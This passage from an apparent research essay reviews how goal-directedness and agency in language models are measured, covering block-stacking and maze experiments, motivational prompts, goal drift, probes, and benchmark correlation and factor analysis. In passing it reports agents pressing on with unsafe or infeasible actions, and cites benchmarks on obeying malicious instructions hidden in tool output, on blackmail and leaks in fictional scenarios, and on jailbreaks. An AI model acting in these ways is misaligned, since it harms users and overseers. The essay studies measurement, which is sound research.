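The exceptions are fairly serious for the first measure, because three of the eight models were Gemini models. For the second measure, the trend is much weaker with the mean than with the median. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to less capable models getting stuck in loops of repeated measuring.

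### Is the shortfall a lack of effort?

The similar orderings are the main evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not of the task. But Everitt and colleagues compare them without a statistic. With eight models, two unrelated orderings would have a rank correlation above 0.64 about one time in 20. Models from the same company also aren't independent.

The four tasks also share some inputs. For example, the full-use return for both Information Gathering and the Combined task depends on the same height-estimation errors. If the height-estimation test overstates a model's ability to measure, its goal-directedness scores on both tasks will be too low. Some agreement between the tasks could therefore come from errors in the shared estimates. All four tasks take place in Blocksworld, so a model that handles this interface well might look goal-directed on all of them. Everitt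 and colleagues would ideally like hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

Another problem is that subtasks also take effort. A model that always measures each block only once, whatever the task, will estimate heights poorly. The simulation will then underestimate its ability, and the model may get a perfect score for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. They reply that if this were wrong, the models would have looked fully goal-directed, or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall. I think this shows that the method can detect some unused ability, but not that it detects all of it, or that it misses the same amount for every model, as a ranking requires.

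The objection I find hardest to answer is that the models may be bad at combining the parts of a task. A person can be good at chopping, frying and timing, and still burn dinner when doing all three at once. If coordination is a separate ability, a model that lacks it will score low on goal-directedness however hard it tries.

Everitt and colleagues have two replies. They read the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks the prompt had to warn them that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so long text doesn't fully explain their worse performance on the full task.

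But taking a model through the subtasks also does the coordinating for it. The tester decides when to measure block b, and the model only has to measure it. So this check is much stronger evidence against the long-text explanation than against the coordination one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about needing more measurements is better evidence of unused ability, since the model had identified the right next step and could easily have taken it.

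Even then, the model may have been pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt. Companies may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. People also balance the task they are given against saving energy.

### Later models, and trying too hard

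Nobody seems to have published a replication of these experiments on later models. Everitt and colleagues also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because the ones they tried often made up the environment's replies. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to them and are more useful as a demonstration of the method.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-use agents tasks where pressing on with the goal was infeasible, unsafe or unreliable. It scored whether an agent intended to press on separately from whether it managed to. On average, agents showed this "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed the undesirable action in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases. *Just Do It!?* attributes these low rates to limited ability, though completion rates alone could make the models look cautious.

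Continuing can also be a sign that an agent isn't adjusting its actions to its goal. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested tool-using agents built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and replaced some of their search results with useless ones. The agents recognised the useless results, but these results mostly didn't make them stop searching. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, partly followed an explicit rule about when to stop.

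Success rates can hide this, because if searches carry no penalty, an agent that knows its deadline can keep searching until then without losing accuracy. An evaluator who counted searches would call that agent persistent. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* has a better test, which checks whether an agent becomes more likely to stop as it judges more results in a row useless. The same test would improve the block experiments. A goal-directed model should take more readings when they disagree and fewer when they agree, whereas a model in a loop would keep taking readings either way.

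### Prompts that change effort

Researchers can also try to change a model's effort without changing its abilities. A prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so if adding a discouraging sentence to the prompt makes the results worse, the model must have had some ability it didn't use.

Everitt and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the Information Gathering task improved its performance, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made its performance worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model's performance remained well below its estimated full-use return. The result covers one model on one task, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

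Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger version. They added ten messages to the start of varied tasks, including coding, creative writing and counting to a billion, and tested five models of roughly the same generation, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some messages promised $1,000, threatened a loss, or appealed to a purpose. Two were discouraging, describing the task as meaningless or effort as futile. Another language model rated the answers for quality and effort.

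The discouraging messages reliably reduced rated effort, rated performance and answer length. The effects of the encouraging messages varied by model and message. When they helped, they raised rated effort more than rated performance. A threatened loss of money worked better than a promised reward for four of the five models.

This asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. The models may already have been using most of their ability, leaving little for encouragement to add. Or encouragement may be a weak way to draw out unused ability, as it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the block experiment. The goal-directedness formula could help decide between these explanations, but it requires an estimate of the full-use return, which Nahum and colleagues didn't make.

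A discouraging message may also change the model's goal, rather than reduce how hard it pursues a fixed one. If a manager tells an employee that there is no point in trying hard, the manager may want a short answer. A model that writes less after such a message could be following its instructions. A cleaner experiment would state the same required standard in every version, for example that the program must pass certain tests, and vary only the motivational message.

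Nahum and colleagues also asked the models how motivated they were, on a scale up to 100. The reports were fairly stable when repeated, and correlated between 0.33 and 0.41 with rated performance. But they mix how much a model wants to do a task with how able it is to do it. The researchers found two factors behind the reports, one for interest, challenge and value, and another for mastery and fear. Overall motivation correlated 0.90 with the first and 0.80 with the second. Some of the correlation with performance could therefore exist because models report less motivation for tasks they can't do.

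A language model might also act discouraged because its training text contains many accounts of people losing heart after being told that their work is pointless. It could do so without having anything like motivation. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose asking models from other developers to predict an experiment's result from the prompt alone before running it. If those models predict the result correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a real internal state from a continuation of familiar text.

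They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4's answers to an anxiety questionnaire became more anxious after stories of trauma and less anxious after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the size and direction of both effects. Nobody has reported such a check for the motivation experiments, but other models would probably predict that a model tries less hard after a message that calls effort futile. The drop in measurements inside larger block tasks seems less open to this problem, because nothing in those prompts suggested taking less care.

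### Changing the goal midway

According to the candidate network for agency, a model's behaviour should change when its goal does. Changing the goal partway through a task tests this more directly than adding a sentence of encouragement.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Their measure of drift is

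drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget.

If an agent invests $80 of a $100 budget in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (80 − 20)/100 = 0.2. Drift ranges from 0, when all the money goes toward the goal, to 1, when all of it goes against it.

When the goal stayed the same, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps, even though the simulated news and messages pushed them toward the other goal. Two experiments then changed the goal:

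- *Announced switch.* The instructions say from the start that the model should minimise emissions until a threshold and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently recognised when the new phase began. Most then had low drift, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to follow the goal they had correctly identified.
- *Replaced goal.* The model pursues profit for 15 steps. The experimenter then rewrites the original instructions so that they ask for low emissions, and watches for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models changed course immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, while the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

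Models differ in how they respond to a changed goal, so such a test can rank them, but it is less clear what the difference consists of. In the second experiment, a model may have overlooked the rewritten instructions, or noticed them and stuck to its earlier pattern. The two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also behaved very differently, so a claim about the model's goal-directedness would have to specify whether it was reasoning before it acted.

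Menon and colleagues come closer to separating ability from its use in an experiment where one model takes over a portfolio from another. GPT-4o-mini ran the portfolio first and left it in a poor state. After GPT-4o-mini's longest runs, GPT-5.1 was the only successor that consistently reduced the drift to zero within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget and because the same models had recovered fully in other settings. The second reason is an informal version of Everitt's comparison of what a model does with what it can do.

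GPT-5-mini drifted under a less explicit prompt, but it followed the goal consistently once the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. Its apparently weak commitment to the goal was therefore at least partly uncertainty about what the goal required. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital triage simulation and found that the effect of inheriting another model's history depended heavily on the environment. This makes it harder to treat resistance to drift as one stable trait.

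Psychologists have a stricter test for telling goal-directed behaviour from habit, called outcome devaluation. A rat might learn to press a lever for sugar, after which the experimenter makes the sugar worthless to it, for example by pairing it with illness. Only a habit would keep the rat pressing. Schulz and Scheuber sketch a version for AI agents, which they haven't run:

1. Train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy at length, to earn rewards by responding to cues.
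2. Make one of the rewards worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that they can't learn during the test, and see whether they still respond for the worthless reward.

The "habit" in the stock-trading experiments comes from earlier in the conversation and would disappear in a new one, whereas devaluation tests what training has put into the weights. Schulz and Scheuber also warn that behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. They would therefore be more convinced by an intervention inside the agent that silences the path from cue to response, if someone can find such a path.

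In all these experiments, somebody else supplies the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In their game, a player repeatedly picks one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe, with no instructions about which potions to pursue. A surprise test at the end covers all the recipes. A player who brewed one known potion throughout would succeed on every attempt but fail the test, so the game separates what a player has learned from what it chose to do.

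The 175 human players gradually explored the potions, and their behavior varied considerably. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single recipe or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, but letting models reason step by step brought only limited improvement. Repeating a success is reasonable when nobody has asked for anything else, so the result doesn't show that the models have less agency than people. It does show that researchers can record a model's choice of goals without deciding in advance which choice is correct, which is difficult to do with automatic benchmarks.

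### Looking inside a model

Behaviour alone may not show what a model is pursuing. A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze might not be heading for the exit, or it might be heading for the exit but have the exit's location wrong. Arghal and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by reading the model's internal activity as well as its moves.

The experiment tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on 300 grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with ten attempts at each. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. As the grids got harder, the share of moves on a shortest route fell, from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the most maze-like ones.

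The researchers also added keys to some of the grids:

- When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time.
- When there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key.
- When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key, 71.4% against 75.5%.

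The result with the useless keys is some evidence against the prediction that changes irrelevant to the goal should make little difference. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model has learned from games that keys mean progress.

The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict facts from a model's internal activations. One probe predicted what was on each square with about 70% accuracy, and its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers treated the resulting map as the model's beliefs about the grid and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the errors may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

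This is a clever way to separate trying from ability, but the number is hard to interpret. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some wrong moves will look right even on an inaccurate map. The real grid generally predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did, which one wouldn't expect if the map captured what the model was acting on. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced an imprecise representation to one position each for the agent and the goal. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but more candidates also make any move more likely to count as right.

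Another probe predicted the model's next moves. It identified the first move 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Its best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, but that is a low bar because routes often continue in the same direction. The activations seem to contain some information about a plan, but mostly about its first few steps. Information about the grid itself became harder to read after the reasoning, and the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

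A probe can show that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it, so Arghal and colleagues ran a small causal experiment. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers changed it when the activations were copied at the text of the grid or just before the answer. As a control, they copied activations between grids that required the same move, and the model's choice stayed the same in all 144 cases.

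The all-layer result is less informative than it sounds because the interventions don't isolate a representation of the goal. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is close to replacing the decision. Arghal and colleagues say that establishing causal links remains an open problem.

The grid-world experiments can't establish the kind of causal attribute that Borsboom's account of validity requires, because they involve only one model and so have no differences between models to explain. The probes recover only the goal's location, not how strongly the model pursues it. Two models could represent the same exit equally well, and one could give up sooner.

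The grid experiments also don't include the kind of task in which the block experiments showed the clearest shortfall. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid so that the model had to explore, even GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and walked toward known dead ends. They left these grids out because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, which is the problem Everitt's formula addresses.

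Combining the two methods would give a stronger test. Researchers could look for a change to internal activity that makes a model measure the blocks more carefully within a larger task without changing its performance on the separate subtasks. If the same change also made the model explore hidden grids more thoroughly and rebuild fallen towers more often, they could reasonably say they had found something like a cause of goal-directedness. They could then check whether differences in this cause between models explain differences in benchmark scores.

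## Do agentic tests agree with each other more than with other tests?

Experiments on effort and goals have covered only a few models each, but benchmark scores exist for hundreds. Researchers can use those scores to check whether agency tests agree more closely with each other than with tests of anything else, as they should if they measure a trait of agency. A high correlation between two agentic benchmarks isn't enough to show this, because tests of quite different things may correlate just as highly.

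### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a standard way for psychologists to check for this pattern. Every test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. A text game meant to measure agency also measures how well a model plays text games, so scores on two such games may correlate for that reason alone. To separate the trait from the method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

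Suppose the traits are agency and one-shot reasoning, and the methods are text games and tool use. That takes four tests:

- *Agency, game.* The model plays a text adventure and has to reach a goal despite setbacks.
- *Reasoning, game.* The model reads a description of one position in a similar game and answers a single question, such as which room must contain the key.
- *Agency, tools.* The model uses a calendar and an email account to arrange a meeting, and some people decline the first proposal.
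- *Reasoning, tools.* The model sees everyone's calendar and enters the one slot that suits them all, in a single tool call.

If the tests work, the correlations across models might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Agency, game | Reasoning, game | Agency, tools | Reasoning, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, game | (0.90) | | | |
| Reasoning, game | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Agency, tools | **0.70** | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
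| Reasoning, tools | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.45 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones are correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske have four requirements:

1. The bold correlations are clearly above zero and reasonably large.
2. They are higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method (0.30 here).
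3. They are higher than the correlations between tests of different traits that share a method (0.45 here).
4. The traits relate to one another in the same way whatever the method. Checking this takes at least three traits. For example, if agency is closer to reasoning than to factual knowledge in the games, the same should be true with the tools.

Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. The same four tests could also produce a very different result:

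| Pair of tests | If traits dominate | If methods dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different method | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Different trait, same method | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Different trait, different method | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the right-hand column, the two games correlate 0.80, although one tests agency and the other tests reasoning. The two agency tests correlate only 0.40. The gap between 0.80 and 0.35 is the amount that a shared method adds to the correlation. Someone who ran only text games would see the 0.80 and might easily conclude that they had found a trait.

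Tests of people can also agree more when they share a method. In one study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, interview scores for people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated 0.64. When an interview measured one attitude and a checklist measured the other, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. The shared interview method may therefore explain much of the 0.64 correlation, which would otherwise suggest a general attitude toward authority.

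Another of their cases is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of an ordinary mental alertness test that used a different kind of task. These correlations showed no sign of social intelligence as a separate trait, and a sceptic about agency would expect the same pattern from agentic benchmarks.

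The matrix is hard to apply to agency because researchers can disagree about whether a feature belongs to the method or the trait. Acting over many steps is part of the trait if agency is the capacity to finish long tasks, but only a format if agency is a propensity to use one's abilities. Researchers who use the propensity definition would also need a multi-step test of something else, such as a long quiz in which the model retrieves each question with a tool but needs only factual knowledge to answer it.

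### How close anyone has come to filling it

Nobody seems to have published such a matrix for agency. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has one for personality, which compares models' answers to a new questionnaire with their answers to an established one. Two questionnaires are rather similar methods, so their agreement is weak evidence of a trait.

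*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), is the closest study of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. To save computing, they left out every task with more than one turn, which excludes agentic benchmarks.

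Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same concept. Knowledge and reasoning, for instance, were not distinguishable. Desai and colleagues also used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to test whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicts how closely two benchmarks agree. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers marked by a language model. In a regression that included both predictors, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

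The method can tell distinct concepts apart. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely sound harmful, and Desai and colleagues needed separate traits to predict the two. So the failure to separate reasoning from knowledge isn't just a sign that the method can't distinguish concepts, though they note that they didn't remove the effect of general ability.

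If even the way of marking an answer affects agreement this strongly, sharing a harness may well have a larger effect on agentic benchmarks.

### Correcting for noise and for general ability

Two things distort the raw correlations. Random error makes tests agree less than the traits behind them do, and differences in general ability make all tests agree more. Psychologists correct for random error by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two benchmarks correlate 0.79 and each has a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation is

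0.79 / √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.79 / 0.90 ≈ 0.88.

(The formula is meant for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations.)

Measurement noise can change whether agentic tests appear to agree more with each other than with other tests. If two agentic tests correlate 0.60 with each other and each correlates 0.65 with a reasoning test, they seem to have more in common with reasoning than with each other. But suppose the agentic tests have a reliability of 0.70, because testers ran each task only once, and the reasoning test has a reliability of 0.95. Correcting for unreliability then reverses the order, since the correlation between the agentic tests becomes 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86 and their correlation with reasoning becomes 0.65 / √(0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.80. Noisy agentic scores could therefore hide a real trait, and nobody can rule this out without repeated runs.

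The correction for general ability is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of equal general ability. Suppose two agentic tests correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.85 each with a general capability index. Then the partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.85²)) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28.

The two tests shared 64% of their variance before the correction for general capability, and about 8% of the remaining variance after it. Two tests can therefore correlate at 0.80 even if agency involves very little beyond general capability.

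Even the partial correlation of 0.28 is uncertain. If the index has a reliability of 0.90, its true correlation with each test is 0.85 / √0.90 ≈ 0.90, and the partial correlation falls to about zero. Including the two tests in the index would bias the estimate downward, because holding the index fixed would then remove some of what they share. With 20 models, a 95% interval around 0.28 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.65, and a researcher would need about 100 unrelated models to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

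People who define agency as a capacity can also object to holding the general index fixed. If agency helps a model on nearly every test, the index partly reflects agency, and holding it fixed removes some of what they want to measure.

### Benchmarks in general agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a matrix of rank correlations for 17 benchmarks (its description of the method says 15). The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so benchmarks on the same subject agree only slightly more than benchmarks on different ones. The categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't test agency directly. But it gives a baseline for agentic benchmarks to exceed, because a correlation of 0.7 between two of them would be about what one finds between a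 maths benchmark and a coding benchmark.

These correlations probably overstate how closely the benchmarks agree on models that people would choose between today. Suppose five models from 2023 and five from 2026 take two benchmarks, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Even if the order within each group of five on one benchmark is unrelated to the order on the other, the rank correlation across all ten models will average 0.76, higher than Epoch's median.

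Epoch AI points out this problem. The models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also share only a few models, with a minimum of five. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine.

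Researchers could reduce the effect of release date by comparing models released within a few months of each other, or by controlling for it in the same way as general ability. Desai and colleagues did something similar by repeating their analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024, and their findings held in both groups. The same check would be useful for agentic benchmarks, but newer models may really be more agentic, in which case controlling for release date would also remove some of the real differences in agency.

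A narrow range of models creates the opposite problem. *APTBench* (2025) compares five general benchmarks of knowledge, coding and maths with SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two parts of tau²-bench. Most of the correlations between the general and agentic benchmarks are weak and negative, which *APTBench* takes as a sign that agentic tasks need distinct skills. But strong models score close together on some of the older general benchmarks, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, and small differences near the top of a scale are mostly noise. Low correlations with general tests would support a trait of agency only if the agentic tests also correlated with each other.

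*AgentVQA* (2026) is a set of visual questions about the kinds of situation that agents face. It reports a rank correlation of 0.895, across 12 models, between its spatial planning questions and the physical tasks of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark. The whole of *AgentVQA* correlates less with three ordinary benchmarks: 0.67 with university-level questions about images, 0.59 with science questions and 0.44 with questions about charts.

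This is close to what Campbell and Fiske ask for, since answering questions and acting in an environment are different methods. However, both tests involve spatial planning, so their agreement may have nothing to do with agency in general. The comparison also used only 150 to 250 questions from each ordinary benchmark, which appears to put those benchmarks at a disadvantage because small samples lower correlations. With 12 models, the uncertainty range for the 0.895 correlation is about 0.65 to 0.97, so it isn't clearly higher than 0.67.

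### Predicting agentic scores from ordinary questions

If agentic benchmarks measure something that ordinary questions don't, it should be hard to predict their scores from ordinary questions. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to do this because running agentic benchmarks is expensive. They had scores for 14 models on four agentic benchmarks and on 44,238 items from 19 non-agentic ones. They tested the method as follows:

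1. Set one of the 14 models aside.
2. Using the other 13, select 100 non-agentic items. The selection favours items on which the models' order resembles their order on the agentic benchmark, and partly also items that reflect the main differences between models across the whole pool.
3. Fit an equation that turns a model's results on those 100 items into a predicted agentic score.
4. Predict the score of the model set aside, and repeat the procedure for each model.

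| Benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

The last three benchmarks involve fixing software or writing tests for it. The prediction for SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but ranks the models least accurately, as we would expect if the 14 models' scores on it are close together. A small error in points is therefore only weak evidence, by itself, that a prediction is good.

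A sceptic about agency can reasonably take this as support. None of the 100 items lets the model recover from a failed command or work on a task for an hour, yet scores on them largely predict which model will do better on a long task. If a special trait accounted for much of the difference between models, ordinary questions should not predict long-task performance this well.

But a test can predict a score without measuring what produces it. Among children of different ages, shoe size predicts vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, companies that train their models well for agentic work may also train them well for everything else. The items that PACE selected fit this explanation. Of the 100 items it chose to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 63 come from two sets of questions about images, although the benchmark involves only text. Song and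 colleagues suggest that these items best separate leading models, whereas most of the models can already handle the coding questions. If so, the image questions would indicate which models are strong overall but reveal little about what fixing software requires.

Having so few models and so many items also creates a risk of overfitting. Among 13 models, more than 300 of the 44,238 items would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with agentic performance, positive or negative, even if none were related to it. (This rough figure treats item scores as continuous.) Song and colleagues show how severe overfitting can be with Lasso, a standard method that selects items and fits the equation in one step. Its average rank correlation was 0.99 on the models used for fitting but 0.46 on models set aside.

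PACE's own figures come from held-out models, so chance correlations can't fully explain them. They may still be too favourable, because 11 of the 14 models come from the same company as another model in the set. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 is held out, Claude Opus 4.6 still helps guide the selection. Holding out all of a company's models at once would be a stricter test. All the agentic scores also come from a single harness, OpenHands, and Song and colleagues don't claim that the method works in others.

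A developer who wants a low-cost forecast of GAIA scores can ignore most of these objections. For the question about agency, the prediction errors would be the most informative data. If models that beat their predicted score on GAIA also tend to beat it on SWT-Bench, the two agentic benchmarks share something that the ordinary questions miss. It might be agency, or it might be how well a model suits OpenHands. If the errors are unrelated, a common trait has little left to explain.

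### An audit that says in advance what should agree

The best example of discriminant testing for agents concerns safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether benchmarks of agent safety can replace one another when a developer chooses a model. They recorded what each benchmark targets before looking at the correlations, tested up to 22 models, and adjusted for knowledge with a combined score from two question sets, MMLU and GPQA.

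Three of the benchmarks had results for most of the models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues compared these with three outside measures: success on tau²-bench, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks). With knowledge held fixed, the rank correlations were as follows, where higher scores always mean safer or better behaviour:

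| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |

The one strong correlation, +0.72, is between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, as expected, because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Both used OpenAI models as graders, so the shared method could have produced some of the agreement. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model, the correlation fell only to +0.67. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled the companies behind the 19 models.

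The two R-Judge rows come from the same answers by the same 20 models. Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe, so a model that calls everything safe gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks is +0.37 for specificity and +0.04 for balanced accuracy. The first figure alone might have been taken as modest evidence that R-Judge predicts good behaviour.

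Small samples were just as misleading. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

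They treat all their analyses as exploratory, partly because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They also calculate that their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more with task success, so the low correlations in that column don't show that the safety benchmarks are independent of task success. An audit of agency tests would face the same limit. It would also need a better adjustment, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning but not the use of tools, and skill with tools could otherwise be mistaken for agency.

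### Tests and ratings of people

Executive function may be the closest human comparison for judging how much good tests of something like agency should agree. It is the set of abilities people use to keep a goal in mind, plan, switch between tasks and resist distraction. Psychologists measure it both with short laboratory tests and with questionnaires about daily life.

The laboratory tests of executive function agree only weakly with each other. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* compares a card-sorting test with tests of fluency, in which people produce as many words or designs as they can. Two scores from the card-sorting test correlated at 0.70, while scores from different tests correlated at 0.32 at most, or 0.42 after correcting for unreliability. This resembles the pattern in which scores depend more on the test method than on the ability being measured,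 although the tests may also measure different parts of executive function.

Tests agree no better with questionnaires. A review, *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children*, concludes that the two seem to measure different things. In *Preschool executive functions and longitudinal school functioning*, none of the parents' ratings were significantly associated with the matching test. *Executive functions in adults born small for gestational age at term* reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.35 between questionnaire scores and a timed test in 32-year-olds, but other correlations in the same data were close to zero.

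Unreliable ratings explain some of this. Parents and teachers in the preschool study agreed at only 0.30 on the overall score. If that is the reliability of a rating, and the test has a reliability of 0.80, the highest expected correlation between them is √(0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.49, even if both measure exactly the same trait. But parents and teachers see children in different settings, so not all of their disagreement is error.

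There is also evidence that the tests and the ratings measure different things. In *Self-report versus performance based executive functioning in people with psychotic disorders*, the laboratory test was associated with other cognitive tests but hardly with daily activities. The questionnaire was associated with every area of daily activity but with almost none of the cognitive tests. One explanation is that a laboratory test measures what people can do for a few minutes with exact instructions, while a questionnaire measures what they usually do over weeks, when they have to organise themselves.

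Benchmarks for language models agree with each other far more than these human tests do, but that doesn't mean they are better tests. The models in Epoch's matrix range from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, a far wider range of general ability than any study of people covers. The executive-function results also suggest that a matrix for agency should include more than benchmarks. Benchmarks measure what a model does when someone gives it a task, so a matrix made only of benchmarks could meet all four of Campbell and Fiske's requirements and still miss propensity. Researchers could add a third method by asking people who have worked with each agent for several weeks how often it gives up and how often it takes a useful step that nobody asked for. They would need at least two raters for each agent to find out whether the raters agree any better than parents and teachers do.

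## Do agentic benchmarks form a dimension of their own?

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis is used to find a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain them all. If agency is a trait distinct from general ability, one factor should raise scores on agentic benchmarks and have little effect on scores on the others.

### How factor analysis works

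The model treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden factors, plus an error that affects only that test:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error.

A loading is the weight of a factor in a test. Suppose a text game and a mock shopping site both depend on general ability (G) and agency (A). G and A are uncorrelated, and everything is on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

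- game = 0.8 G + 0.4 A + error
- shopping = 0.7 G + 0.5 A + error

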